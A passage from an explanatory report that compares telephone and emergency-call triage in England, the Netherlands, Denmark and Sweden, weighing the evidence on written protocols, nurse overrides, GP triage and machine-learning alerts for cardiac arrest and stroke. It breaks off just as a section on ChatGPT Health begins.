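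In 2020, the team issued 35 releases instead of the usual six or seven. To save time, NHS Digital approved changes first and the oversight group reviewed them afterwards. One release corrected a mistake so that people over 65 would get a full set of questions about breathlessness. Even with the faster releases, the program did not include loss of taste and smell as a symptom until 22 May, four days after the media began reporting it. During those four days, advisers told callers that it was not a symptom of COVID-19.

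The team also rejects requests. In July 2026, it took one day to reject a London Ambulance Service proposal to add previous neurosurgery to the program. NHS England (2026) explained that NHS Pathways works from symptoms and has no separate route for every operation or condition.

### Running the same child through two scripts

A more contentious refusal followed the death of three-year-old Theo Tuikubulau from sepsis in July 2022. His mother had told call handlers that his lips had turned "a little blue" and that he was fighting for every breath. MPDS, the program used by the local 999 service, put the call in Category 1, the highest ambulance priority, while NHS Pathways put it in Category 2. In *Theo Tuikubulau*, the coroner, Wiltshire (2026), quotes NHS England's acknowledgement that NHS Pathways did not check for blue lips as a sign of ineffective breathing.

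After a review, NHS England (2026) decided against any change. It argued that giving top priority to every patient with any blueness would send out too many urgent ambulances and might delay help for the sickest. The concern is reasonable, but NHS England did not estimate how many extra ambulances the change would require. It also said that both programs would put a child like Theo in Category 1. The coroner asked how that could be true, since the inquest had heard that both programs triaged him correctly and reached different results.

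NHS England (2026) responded by asking for test calls about a child who was fighting for breath and drifting in and out of consciousness. Both programs gave Category 1, as long as the call handler recorded the child as not fully conscious. In NHS Pathways, a conscious toddler who is fighting for breath may get either category, depending on the answers to a few more questions. NHS England promised to remind 111 and 999 services that a child under five who drifts in and out of consciousness counts as unconscious.

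Because the questions were written down, NHS England could test them again four years later and find which answer determined the priority. But a test call cannot show what the original caller said or how the patient sounded. Investigators need a recording for that, and in the COVID-19 cases they often had none. One of the men's calls went to an extension that nobody had set up to record. The partner of another, Patrick, remembered three conversations with 111, but neither company involved supplied a recording, and one suggested that the caller might have hung up before anyone answered.

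The investigators also asked how many callers with other illnesses had been advised to stay at home. The NHS supplied some figures for the main service and none for the separate line. The investigators knew that the line's assessment had no question about diabetes, but not how many people with diabetes it had advised to stay at home.

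## The Dutch triage standard tested against patients' diagnoses

Most studies of NHS 111 judged triage by whether the caller went to hospital. Dutch researchers have followed callers until they had a diagnosis, then compared the diagnosis with the urgency the software suggested and the urgency the nurse settled on. This lets them estimate how many strokes and heart attacks a written protocol misses, and whether nurses who overrule it catch more.

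### From the vital signs to an urgency level

Out-of-hours GP services in the Netherlands have used the Netherlands Triage Standard (NTS) since 2011, three years after the study of Dutch centres in which actors posed as patients. An expert panel developed the NTS from Dutch telephone guidelines and the Manchester Triage System, which most European countries use to sort patients in emergency departments. Nurses take the calls under a GP's supervision.

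Willemsen (2023), in *Acute pijn op de borst* ("Acute chest pain"), gives the example of a 67-year-old man who phones at four in the morning after being woken by a severe, pressing pain in the middle of his chest. The pain spreads to both arms, and he feels sick and is sweating heavily. The nurse first checks his airway, breathing, circulation and consciousness, and sends an ambulance at once if his life is in immediate danger. Otherwise, the nurse picks the complaint that seems most severe from a list of 56, here chest pain. The nurse then goes through about five questions before the program produces an urgency level, according to *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath* (Spek, Venekamp and colleagues, 2024).

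| Level | Meaning | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| U0 | Loss of vital functions | Ambulance immediately |
| U1 | Unstable vital functions | Ambulance within 15 minutes |
| U2 | Vital functions in danger, or organ damage | GP within an hour |
| U3 | Possible risk of harm, or human reasons | GP within three hours |
| U4 | Marginal risk of harm | Appointment or telephone advice within 24 hours |
| U5 | No risk of harm | Telephone advice |

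The nurse may change the level, with or without consulting the GP. Nurses should record a reason but can finish the call without one.

These overrides are part of the design. In *Verantwoording doorgevoerde aanpassingen in versie 11.10*, which explains the 2025 changes to the standard, the foundation that maintains it, Stichting NTS, says its editors leave the caller's circumstances and alarm signals out of the written criteria because nurses must always weigh them anyway. Measuring the program's accuracy without overrides therefore tests it in a way it was not meant to be used.

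### Overrides in calls about stroke and breathlessness

*Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack* examined 1,269 calls to nine centres around Utrecht between 2014 and 2016. The patients' symptoms suggested a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. Half had a stroke or TIA, and another 4.8% had a different life-threatening condition, such as meningitis. Spek and colleagues studied 1,833 adults who called two centres about shortness of breath between September 2020 and August 2021. About one in six had a life-threatening condition, most often severe COVID-19 or acute heart failure.

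In both studies, researchers listened to the recordings without knowing the diagnosis, which came from the patient's own GP. They generally counted U1 and U2 as urgent.

| | Stroke symptoms | Shortness of breath |
|---|---|---|
| Callers with a serious diagnosis | 55% | 17% |
| Sensitivity of the program alone | 72% | 56% |
| Sensitivity after overrides | 86% | 54% |
| Specificity of the program alone | 48% | 61% |
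| Specificity after overrides | 40% | 65% |
| Calls with an override | 42.6% | 30.2% |
| Share of overrides that were upgrades | 67% | 41% |

The stroke figures slightly favor the program because the researchers also accepted U3 for a TIA or minor stroke. Without that allowance, the program's sensitivity would be about 68%. It rated 52 of the 201 patients with a major stroke U3 or lower.

Nurses' overrides gave an adequate urgency rating to about 100 more patients with a serious diagnosis, but a needlessly urgent rating to about 45 more patients without one. The researchers suggest that overrides made triage safer without making it less efficient, because the confidence intervals for specificity with and without overrides overlap. The overlap is weak evidence because both figures come from the same callers, and the fall of eight percentage points in specificity means more unnecessary urgent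 visits. But sensitivity rose by more than specificity fell, so the nurses' changes must have reflected something about the patients that the program had not used, and not just greater caution.

Doctors may deserve some of the credit, since nurses consulted the supervising GP in 59% of these calls. In a fifth of calls, the nurse had not entered the new level, so a panel of three experienced GPs determined it without knowing the diagnosis. Those calls account for nearly half of all overrides, so the 86% depends partly on the panel's interpretation.

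Overrides improved triage much less for breathless callers. The program rated 170 of the 305 patients with life-threatening conditions as urgent, and overrides changed that to 165, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among the other 1,528 callers, overrides reduced the number rated urgent by about 60. Of the callers rated low urgency after overrides, 12% still had a life-threatening condition. Before overrides, the program had given a low urgency to 13 of the 14 patients with anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction.

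The pandemic does not seem to explain these results. Leaving out the patients with severe COVID-19 raises the program's sensitivity only from 56% to 58%. *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on the accuracy of telephone triage* found a sensitivity of 64% for breathless callers in spring 2019 and 60% in spring 2020, which is no clear difference. The services probably catch more than 54% of all breathing emergencies, because the 2024 study left out callers whose breathing was bad enough to fail the vital-signs check, and nurses should find those emergencies easier to recognise.

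### Why nurses raised one group and lowered the other

Sensitivity improved in the study where nurses mostly raised the urgency, but not in the one where they mostly lowered it. Spek and colleagues also cite an earlier Dutch study of chest discomfort, in which overrides raised sensitivity from 73% to 86% and reduced specificity from 43% to 34%. They suggest that nurses find calls about chest pain more stressful because missed heart attacks account for most of the calamities at these services. Nurses presumably also know that neurological symptoms are often serious. If so, their judgment improves safety most for complaints they already fear, and less when a dangerous illness resembles an ordinary chest infection.

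This pattern fits the Schmitt-Thompson rule against downgrading, but it does not prove that the downgrades did any harm. The studies took place in different years and covered different complaints, and nurses chose which calls to override. The accuracy figures combine upgrades and downgrades, so a few harmful downgrades could have cancelled out a similar number of useful upgrades. Some overrides could not affect accuracy. A downgrade from U4 to U5, for example, leaves the caller in the low-urgency group.

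The nurses may also have been responding sensibly to how ill each group was. The program rated 61% of the callers with stroke symptoms as urgent, and 55% had a serious diagnosis. It rated 42% of the breathless callers as urgent, but only 17% had a serious diagnosis. A nurse with a rough idea of those risks would have more reason to lower the urgency for breathlessness than for a possible stroke. A trial could test the effect of downgrades more directly by randomising evenings, as the Wiltshire researchers did, and letting nurses override the program freely on some evenings but only raise its urgency rating on others.

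### Feverish children

Gottwald, de Bont and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of the Dutch Triage standard in managing fever in children*, analysed 22,089 out-of-hours consultations from 2015 and 2016. They had no final diagnoses, so they used the GP's decision to refer a child to hospital or other specialist care as a sign of serious illness. After adjustment for age, sex and other factors, the referral rate fell steadily as urgency decreased, from 29% at U1 to 11.6% at U2, 3.7% at U3 and 0.8% at U5.

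The program therefore ranked the children in a sensible order, but this does not show how many serious illnesses it missed. GPs referred 1.4% of the children triaged as U4 or U5, and without follow-up the researchers could not tell how many of these referrals reflected triage errors. In 64% of all consultations, the GP neither referred the child nor prescribed anything, which suggests that many of the visits were not medically urgent.

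The records showed an override in only 7.8% of these consultations and did not show whether it raised or lowered the urgency. The true share is probably higher, because the stroke researchers found many overrides only by listening to the calls, and Gottwald and colleagues had no recordings.

Stichting NTS has since tried to make one part of the nurse's judgment about children more explicit. Its *Verantwoording doorgevoerde aanpassingen in versie 11.20*, from January 2026, describes a new criterion for whether a child is ill in a different way from usual. If the child also seems ill, the two together lead to U3. The editors say this makes the assessment more objective, although the answer still depends on what the parent has noticed.

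### Two short scores for chest pain

The standard's protocol for chest pain also began as expert opinion, and nobody validated it before services started using it. After the vital-signs check, its questions covered the type, duration, severity, course, location and spread of the pain, and any accompanying symptoms. They did not cover the patient's age or history of heart disease.

Researchers had already developed short scores to help GPs rule out heart disease in patients with chest pain. The Marburg Heart Score gives one point for each of these:

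- the patient is a man of at least 55 or a woman of at least 65;
- the patient has known disease of the arteries;
- exercise makes the pain worse;
- pressing on the chest does not reproduce the pain; and
- the patient thinks the heart is the cause.

The INTERCHEST score is similar but adds a point if the discomfort feels like pressure, and uses the doctor's suspicion of a serious condition instead of the patient's. For telephone triage, researchers replaced the doctor's suspicion with the nurse's, so the nurse's instinct became one point in a written rule instead of a reason to override it.

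*Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score* (Manten, De Clercq and colleagues, 2022) applied both scores retrospectively to 1,433 patients who had called a centre in Alkmaar in 2017. It looked for major events within six weeks, meaning deaths and urgent conditions that needed hospital treatment. *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage* (Manten, Melessen and colleagues, 2026) tested the scores prospectively at the same centre. Nurses asked the extra questions during calls between December 2022 and May 2023, but the scores did not affect patients' care.

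| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Major events missed | Needless urgent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2022 study: 1,433 patients, 235 major events** | | | | |
| Dutch standard | 83.0% | 42.3% | 40 | 691 |
| Marburg, 2 points or more | 82.1% | 58.8% | 42 | 494 |
| INTERCHEST, 2 points or more | 81.7% | 61.6% | 43 | 460 |
| **2026 study: 280 patients, 36 major events** | | | | |
| Dutch standard | 97.2% | 19.7% | 1 | 196 |
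| Marburg, 2 points or more | 88.9% | 27.9% | 4 | 176 |
| INTERCHEST, 1 point or more | 86.1% | 26.6% | 5 | 179 |

In the retrospective study, the scores would have avoided about 200 needless urgent ratings while missing two or three more major events. But the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same patients on whom they measured accuracy, and cut-offs chosen that way often do worse on new patients. INTERCHEST did worse in the prospective study, where a cut-off of two points, the best in 2022, would have missed 12 of the 36 major events. Lowering the cut-off to one point reduced the misses to five but removed most of the gain in specificity.

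The Marburg score had a similar problem. Its sensitivity would approach the standard's only if even a single point counted as urgent. At that threshold, 95% of the callers would be classed as urgent, and two major events would still be missed.

The prospective study is weak evidence about the exact accuracy of any of the three tools. The standard's results differ from those of the scores by only three or four patients. The researchers had aimed to include at least 70 major events but got 36, because nurses completed the extra questions for only 280 of the 1,254 eligible callers.

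Nurses requested an ambulance for 55% of those 280 callers, compared with 32% of the others. Callers who sounded well, including any with a hidden heart attack, were therefore more likely to be left out of the analysis. This probably made the standard look more sensitive and less specific than it is, and may explain much of the rise in its sensitivity from 83.0% to 97.2%. The study gives no good reason to replace the standard with either score, but the standard may miss more than 3% of major events.

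### A statistical model becomes a written rule

In October 2024, the foundation revised the chest-pain protocol to include elements of Safety First, a statistical model that Dutch researchers had published in 2022. The model estimates a caller's risk of acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and unstable angina. Researchers had learned from patient data which facts mattered, and the model used a weighted calculation to combine them. The protocol instead uses an explicit decision tree, a series of conditions that each lead to an urgency level.

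van der Geest and Postuma (2024), in *Testscenario’s*, provide worked examples that software suppliers can use to check the new rules. In one, staff triage a 55-year-old man with chest pain in person. He starts at U5 and moves to U3 because he is over 40. Since he is also a man of at least 55 who made contact between midnight and 9 a.m., he then moves to U1. He reaches that level without answering any question about the pain itself. If the same conditions apply by phone, so would the 67-year-old man who called at four in the morning.

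Spek, Venekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Development and internal validation of a diagnostic prediction model for life-threatening events*, suggest that the hour of a call is informative because cardiovascular problems peak in the early morning and people with milder complaints are less likely to wake up and phone at night.

Manten and colleagues also applied the revised protocol to their 280 callers. It rated 94 of them as urgent, compared with 231 under the old version. Specificity rose to 67.2%, but the revised protocol missed 22 of the 36 major events, including 6 of the 13 cases of acute coronary syndrome.

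This test may exaggerate the danger. Nurses had not asked some of the questions in the new protocol, and the researchers treated any symptom they could not find in the records as absent. If a new rule raised the urgency for diabetes, for example, a patient with diabetes whom nobody had asked about it could be given too low an urgency level. Answers to some of the old questions were also missing from the records, including those about accompanying symptoms for 57% of the 280 callers and about the spread of the pain for 46%. The original model predicted only acute coronary syndrome, so it may be less useful for finding other emergencies, such as a blood clot in the lungs.

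Nobody had validated the decision tree on a separate group of patients before services began using it. Earlier tests of the statistical model could not show how well the tree would work, because turning a weighted calculation into yes-or-no conditions can change which patients are classed as urgent. Manten and colleagues say their results raise safety concerns and call for a proper evaluation.

The foundation has continued to change the chest-pain rules. Stichting NTS reports that its editorial board, which includes a triage nurse, doctors and ambulance staff, makes every decision by consensus and records the reasons. In March 2025, the board decided that a patient with chest pain who is both pale and sweating should be U1. The protocol already gave such patients U1 if the nurse described their colour as "ashen", but nurses sometimes chose "pale" and got too low an urgency. Under the new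 rule, either word leads to U1. The entry includes no estimate of how many more ambulances will be sent as a result.

The same release added a criterion for factors that raise the urgency of chest pain, including a history of heart disease, which both scores had used. It also required suppliers to make their software fill in relevant answers about age, sex and time of contact automatically, so nurses don't have to remember to ask for them.

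### A prediction model for breathless callers

The standard's questions about shortness of breath are likely candidates for a similar revision. They cover whether the patient is coughing up blood, drooling or seriously ill, or has a fever. In their 2025 study, Spek and colleagues used 1,952 calls, mostly the same ones as in their earlier study, to find out which facts best predicted a life-threatening condition.

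They used logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each fact to estimate the patient's risk, *p*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* represents a fact about the call, and each *b* is the weight of that fact. For example, one *x* is 1 if the patient has a fever and 0 if not. The weights add up on a logarithmic scale, so each fact multiplies the odds of a life-threatening condition.

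| Fact | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Cannot speak in full sentences | 3.27 |
| Coughing | 1.77 |
| Someone else calls for the patient | 1.65 |
| Fever | 1.51 |
| Call between midnight and 8 a.m. | 1.48 |
| Wheezing | 1.32 |

The model also includes age and sex. For a patient who would otherwise have a 5% risk, the risk rises to about 22% if his wife makes the call and he cannot speak in full sentences, and to about 30% if she also calls at night. Someone else made the call for 73.5% of the patients with a life-threatening condition and 46.1% of the others. Few doctors would treat a call from a patient's wife as a red flag, but the model can give it some weight without sending an ambulance every time a relative calls.

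Adding the patient's medical history and medication did not improve the predictions, so the researchers left them out. Skipping these questions would also save time during the call.

A service that used the model would still have to decide how high a risk counts as urgent.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model, urgent at a risk of 10% or more | 89% | 48% |
| Model, urgent at 17% or more | 69% | 69% |
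| Model, urgent at 25% or more | 54% | 82% |
| Current standard, before overrides | 56% | 61% |
| Current standard, after overrides | 54% | 65% |

At a cut-off of 17%, the model beats the current standard on both measures. At 25%, it matches the standard's sensitivity after overrides, with far fewer needless urgent ratings. Choosing a cut-off also makes explicit how much over-triage the service will accept. Of every ten callers with a risk of exactly 10%, nine will not have a life-threatening condition, so a service that chooses a 10% cut-off accepts nine needless urgent responses to catch one more emergency.

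These figures may be too optimistic, because the researchers built and tested the model on the same callers. They corrected the measure of overall performance for this, and the correction was small. They also had to estimate many missing answers statistically, including those about wheezing, which were missing for a third of the calls. The data were collected during the pandemic, when the mix of illnesses was unusual.

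Spek and colleagues therefore want to test the model on calls from another period before anyone uses it. They then plan to work with nurses, GPs and patients to turn it into a decision scheme, and to compare that scheme with the current rules in one region. Ideally, nurses there would ask both sets of questions and record the answers, so researchers would not have to estimate what callers might have said.

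## Denmark: nurses bound to software, doctors without it, and a listening algorithm

The Dutch studies compared a program's urgency level with the one the nurse settled on. Denmark allows a broader comparison, because two of its regions staff their out-of-hours lines differently. Nurses on Copenhagen's 1813 line must use decision support software, while general practitioners (GPs) in central Denmark triage callers without it. Copenhagen's ambulance service has also tried software that transcribes emergency calls as they happen and warns the person answering of a possible cardiac arrest.

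### Two regions, three kinds of triager

GPs in the Central Denmark Region have triaged out-of-hours calls since a reform in 1992. The Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, adopted its present system in January 2014. Nurses there can pass difficult calls to doctors, who also answer many calls directly. The doctors come from specialties such as surgery and anaesthesiology, and few are GPs. They don't have to use the nurses' software.

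People call the line that serves their region, so where they live determines who triages them. Researchers call this a natural experiment because they didn't assign the callers to groups themselves. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) used it to compare 1,294 recorded calls, drawn at random from November and December 2016. Medical students beeped out anything that revealed the triager's profession or service. Twenty-four doctors with experience of telephone triage then rated the calls, one doctor per call.

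| | Nurses, software compulsory | GPs, no software | Other doctors, software optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 3.7% | 7.3% | 6.1% |
| Over-triage | 9.1% | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| Average length of call | 4 min 44 s | 2 min 57 s | 4 min 1 s |
| Poor at asking the essential questions | 28% | 36% | 44% |
| Poor at asking about medical history and drugs | 40% | 50% | 59% |
| Poor safety-netting, where relevant | 34% | 41% | 41% |

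The first two rows count only errors the researchers considered clinically relevant, meaning the two worst grades in each direction on their seven-point scale. The nurses' 3.7% includes moderate under-triage, which is unlikely to have severe consequences, so it is not a rate of dangerous mistakes. With mild errors included, nurses under-triaged 10.3% of calls and each group of doctors under-triaged 17.8%.

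For every 1,000 calls, nurses under-triaged 36 fewer callers than GPs did and over-triaged 48 more. Under-triage is the more dangerous error, so the nurses' triage seems better as long as the clinics can absorb the extra visits. If the two errors were equally bad, the GPs' triage would be slightly better.

The nurses' calls also lasted 107 seconds longer than the GPs' on average. Central Denmark's line received 697,000 calls in 2014, and an extra 107 seconds on each would add about 21,000 hours of telephone time a year. Some of the difference may come from how staff are paid rather than from the software, since central Denmark pays its GPs a fee for each service and Copenhagen pays its staff by the hour.

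### How much credit the software deserves

Nurses and GPs in this study differed in training, pay, employer and region as well as in their use of software. Any of these differences could have affected the results, so we can't conclude that compulsory questions halve under-triage.

Copenhagen's other doctors, the third group, worked for the same service as the nurses, but their rate of under-triage was closer to that of the GPs 150 kilometres away. The service alone therefore probably doesn't explain the nurses' result. Over-triage was about half as common among GPs as among the other doctors, which suggests that a GP's training helps avoid it. GPs see more patients with minor illnesses in their daytime work than surgeons do. But the difference in under-triage between the nurses and Copenhagen's doctors is based on only a few dozen calls, and chance could explain it. The researchers also didn't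 record how often those doctors chose to use the software.

Nurses could also pass a call to a doctor, whereas GPs had to decide their hard calls themselves. When a nurse passed on a call, the raters judged only the nurse's part, and they could mark it as optimal if the nurse should have handed the call over. According to a later paper on the same two services, nurses passed on about 11% of their calls. If the sample was typical and raters approved every handover, nurses would have had to under-triage about a third of those calls to match the GPs' rate. That share seems too high for handovers to explain the whole difference, though they could explain part of it.

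Two other weaknesses of the study probably worked against the nurses. Sixteen of the raters were GPs from central Denmark and eight were doctors from the 1813 line, and each group gave slightly higher marks to calls handled by its own members. No nurses were on the panel, so nurses got no such benefit. When Graversen and colleagues adjusted for this, the nurses came out slightly better on most of the specific skills. The researchers could not adjust the raters' overall impressions, which were less favourable to the nurses. The median score for professional quality was 6 out of 10 for the nurses' calls and 7 for the GPs' calls, even though nurses had done at least as well on most of the individual items.

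The second weakness is that a rater knows only what is on the recording. If a GP never asks whether a vomiting child has hit their head, the rater doesn't find out either, and may approve advice that one more question would have shown to be unsafe. This would bias the ratings in favour of the shortest calls, which were the GPs'. Following patients to a diagnosis, as the Dutch researchers did, would have avoided the problem.

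The nurses' lower rate of under-triage is therefore probably real, but its cause is uncertain. The most direct evidence that the software helped is that nurses were better at what it prompts them to do, such as asking the essential questions. But they may have done better because they are more used to working through a list.

### Adults with abdominal pain

A random sample of calls includes few dangerous ones. *Factors associated with undertriage and overtriage in telephone triage* (Graversen, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) reports ratings of 405 calls about abdominal pain in adults aged 30 and over. Such pain can come from a burst ulcer, an inflamed pancreas, a heart attack or a tear in the aorta, and callers with very different illnesses may describe it in similar words. The raters did not know that these calls were a special group.

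The nurses' risk of under-triage was again about half that of the GPs (a ratio of 0.47), and their risk of over-triage was almost four times as high. Both estimates are imprecise, because the raters found only 32 under-triaged calls and 24 over-triaged ones. If the two groups were of equal size, the ratios imply that nurses under-triaged about 10 calls and GPs about 22, while nurses over-triaged about 19 and GPs about 5. Nurses would then have under-triaged about 12 fewer calls and over-triaged about 14 more, much the same trade-off as in the random sample.

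GPs may also see their task differently from nurses. Graversen and colleagues cite interviews in which nurses described themselves as providing a service rather than controlling access to care. A GP who sees the job as gatekeeping will send fewer people in, with or without the software.

Triagers under-triaged 13.2% of the abdominal-pain calls at night and 6.4% of those at other times. The odds of a possible error were also higher overnight among clinicians who took calls from NHS 111. Staff may be tired at night, or they may set a higher bar for offering appointments because fewer are available. The raters also knew the time of each call and may have applied a different standard to night calls. In the random sample, the researchers found no association between night calls and under-triage.

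### An alert that dispatchers could ignore

Copenhagen's emergency number, 112, has used a model that analyzes calls without supplying questions to ask, unlike the nurses' software. It converts the conversation to text and updates the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest every second. If the probability passes a set threshold, a warning appears on the dispatcher's screen. The model learned which words and patterns were associated with cardiac arrest from recordings of past calls, and no written rule links specific phrases to the warning.

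A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest quickly can tell the caller how to give chest compressions until the ambulance arrives. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of the warnings that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Each time the model identified a suspected arrest, a computer randomly showed or suppressed the warning. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could heed a warning by sending an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle at once, or ignore it.

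Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests (93.1%) when they saw the warning and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not. Chance could easily explain the difference. Dispatchers were no faster with the warning and gave instructions for chest compressions about as often.

Yet the model was better than the dispatchers at detecting arrests. Across all 169,049 calls it processed, it flagged 85.0% of the 1,110 arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. In the trial, it also flagged arrests about 20 seconds before the dispatchers recognised them.

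The trial failed to show a benefit partly because Blomberg and colleagues could randomise only calls that the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognised over 90% of those arrests without help. The warning could therefore raise recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, which was impossible even if dispatchers had followed every warning. The results are compatible with anything from a fall in recognition of about 1.6 points to a rise of 6.8, which would have meant that the warning prevented most of the misses. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the warning had no benefit.

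Dispatchers missed 22 arrests in the warning group even though the model had flagged every one. They had good reason to be sceptical, because 82% of the warnings in that group were false. As *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, the tool also gave no reasons for its predictions, so a dispatcher could not tell a warning based on "he's gone blue" from one based on a misheard word. Blomberg and colleagues regret not having trained the dispatchers more, and they suggest that the model needs to give fewer false warnings. They also suspect that dispatchers learned from the warnings they saw and became better at recognising arrests in calls without a warning, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

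Copenhagen could instead have made the warning binding, setting a minimum response that dispatchers could not lower. The researchers estimate that if dispatchers had obeyed every warning in both groups, they would have caught 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances as part of a full cardiac-arrest response, increasing the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest caught. A service might accept this for a condition that kills within minutes, or it might decide that those ambulances would save more people elsewhere. When the warning is optional, each dispatcher has to make that choice during the call.

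The region adopted the model anyway, and kept the warnings optional. Region Hovedstaden's *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* (2021), a catalogue of the Capital Region's AI projects, describes the model as a regular part of decision support, under a headline that means "Artificial intelligence saves more lives", though the trial had not measured survival. In the catalogue, Freddy Lippert, the ambulance service's director and a co-author of the trial, says the model makes it possible to recognise 10% more cardiac arrests. That is roughly the model's advantage over dispatchers working alone, but the trial did not show that dispatchers recognised that many more arrests when they used it.

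### Strokes on the 1813 line

Strokes are harder to recognise on the 1813 line than on 112, because people with obvious symptoms usually ring the emergency number. Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues trained a similar model on more than 1.5 million recorded calls from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on calls to 1813 from 2021 (*A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls*, 2023). They took the true diagnoses from Denmark's national stroke register, which relies on brain scans and a neurologist's examination.

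| | Cardiac arrest, 112 line | Stroke, 1813 line |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 169,049 | 344,030 |
| Share of calls with the condition | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Sensitivity of staff | 77.5% | 52.7% |
| Sensitivity of the model | 85.0% | 63.0% |
| Share of staff's suspicions that were right | 55.8% | 17.1% |
| Share of the model's warnings that were right | 17.8% | 24.9% |

The cardiac-arrest model found more arrests than staff did but raised many more false alarms. The stroke model flagged about 78 more of the 757 strokes than staff had recognised, with about 500 fewer false alarms. If the researchers lowered its threshold until it caught about 73% of strokes, its warnings would still be right more often than the suspicions of staff.

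These figures come from recordings, though, and the model had the whole conversation. The word "ambulance" pushed it most strongly towards predicting a stroke. Staff on 1813 seldom send one, so a nurse who says the word has often already recognised the emergency. The model had partly learned to copy the nurse, and a warning that depends on hearing the nurse send an ambulance is of no use to that nurse. Other influential terms, including "double vision", "slurred speech", "suddenly" and "left", could help during a call, but the study does not show how early the model would have given its warning.

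The headline figures also exclude another 231,009 calls from 2021. Staff had not entered a diagnostic category for these calls, so the researchers could not tell whether staff had suspected a stroke. The calls included 679 strokes, almost as many as in the main test, and the model caught only 48.3% of them. Its sensitivity across both groups was about 56%.

Wenstrup and colleagues simulated staff following fixed rules, such as treating a call as a stroke whenever the model identified one. They found the results encouraging, but they think overruling staff this way is impractical and want the model to support them instead. They expect the model's larger advantage over staff to affect the result of any trial, but nobody seems to have published a trial of the stroke model since.

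The problem it was meant to solve persists. *LiVE-STROKE* (2026) studied emergency calls in which bystanders sent live video to Copenhagen's dispatchers. The dispatchers had not suspected a stroke in 46% of the cases where doctors later diagnosed one, and only 16% of the strokes they did suspect were confirmed.

### A Swedish model that dispatchers followed

*Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a 2026 systematic review, found only three studies of AI for recognising cardiac arrest and activating the emergency response. The best recent evidence on whether staff will act on a model's advice comes from a different task, choosing which of several waiting patients should get the next ambulance. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which a model advised dispatchers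 on this choice at two Swedish dispatch centres.

In this trial, nurses used rule-based software to question callers and set each patient's priority, without input from the model. The model compared only adults whom a nurse had already judged to need an ambulance without lights and sirens, based on the nurse's notes and the recorded answers. When two or more such patients were waiting, the dispatcher pressed a button and, in half of the cases, saw which patient the model rated most at risk. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses and decided.

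The researchers checked these decisions against NEWS, a score based on vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate, which ambulance crews usually measured on arrival. Dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the patient with the highest score in 68.3% of 660 cases with the model's advice, compared with 62.5% of 585 cases without it. Choosing at random would have been correct in 55.7% of cases, because ties counted as correct.

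Dispatchers followed the advice in 80.9% of cases. Without seeing it, they chose the same patient as the model in 54.0%, so the advice clearly changed their choices. Several differences from Copenhagen may explain why it had this effect. The Swedish dispatchers asked for the advice, while Copenhagen's warning interrupted a call. Following the advice also required no extra ambulance, since one of the waiting patients would get the vehicle either way. Some dispatchers apparently wanted the advice enough to press the button again when the computer had assigned them to the group without it.

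The benefit to patients is less certain. The difference was barely statistically significant, and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that rerunning the random process that fills in missing vital signs can make it non-significant. They stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Better ordering of the queue also does not prove that patients recovered better.

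Showing dispatchers how confident the model was did not help them decide when to trust it. The model picked the patient with the highest score in 78.5% of the cases where it was confident and 67.4% of those where it was not, but dispatchers followed it about equally often in both (81.7% and 80.3%). If they had always followed it, they would have been right in 72.2% of cases. Letting the model decide when it was confident and the dispatchers decide when it was not would have done about as well, at 71.8%.

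Norwegian researchers have tried to improve stroke recognition by adding patients' medical records and prescriptions to the call transcript. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, report a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 79.6% on 2,980 past calls to the emergency centre in Bergen. The model flagged 9 of 14 strokes that staff had missed, a promising result from a very small sample. Strokes made up 23% of the test calls, far more than in ordinary work. The centre handles about 56,000 emergency calls a year, so at 79.6% specificity the model would raise around 11,000 false alarms annually. Copenhagen's dispatchers had ignored correct warnings when there were far fewer false alarms. Iversen and colleagues had not yet adjusted the model's threshold. Raising it would reduce false alarms but miss more strokes.

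All these models advise a trained person, who can still question the caller and reject the advice. The Capital Region has also approved money for a voicebot and digital assistants to make the 1813 line easier to reach, according to its *Forslag til at øge tilgængeligheden til regionens akuttelefon 1813*.

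## ChatGPT Health tested on emergencies

Copenhagen's dispatchers could ignore a warning from their software, but someone who describes chest pain to a chatbot at home has no dispatcher to check the advice. Researchers have tested this kind of unaided triage most closely on ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT. Users can connect their medical records and health apps to it and ask about test results, symptoms or diet. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) says that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, and that the company does not intend the product for diagnosis or treatment.

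### What OpenAI has published about escalation

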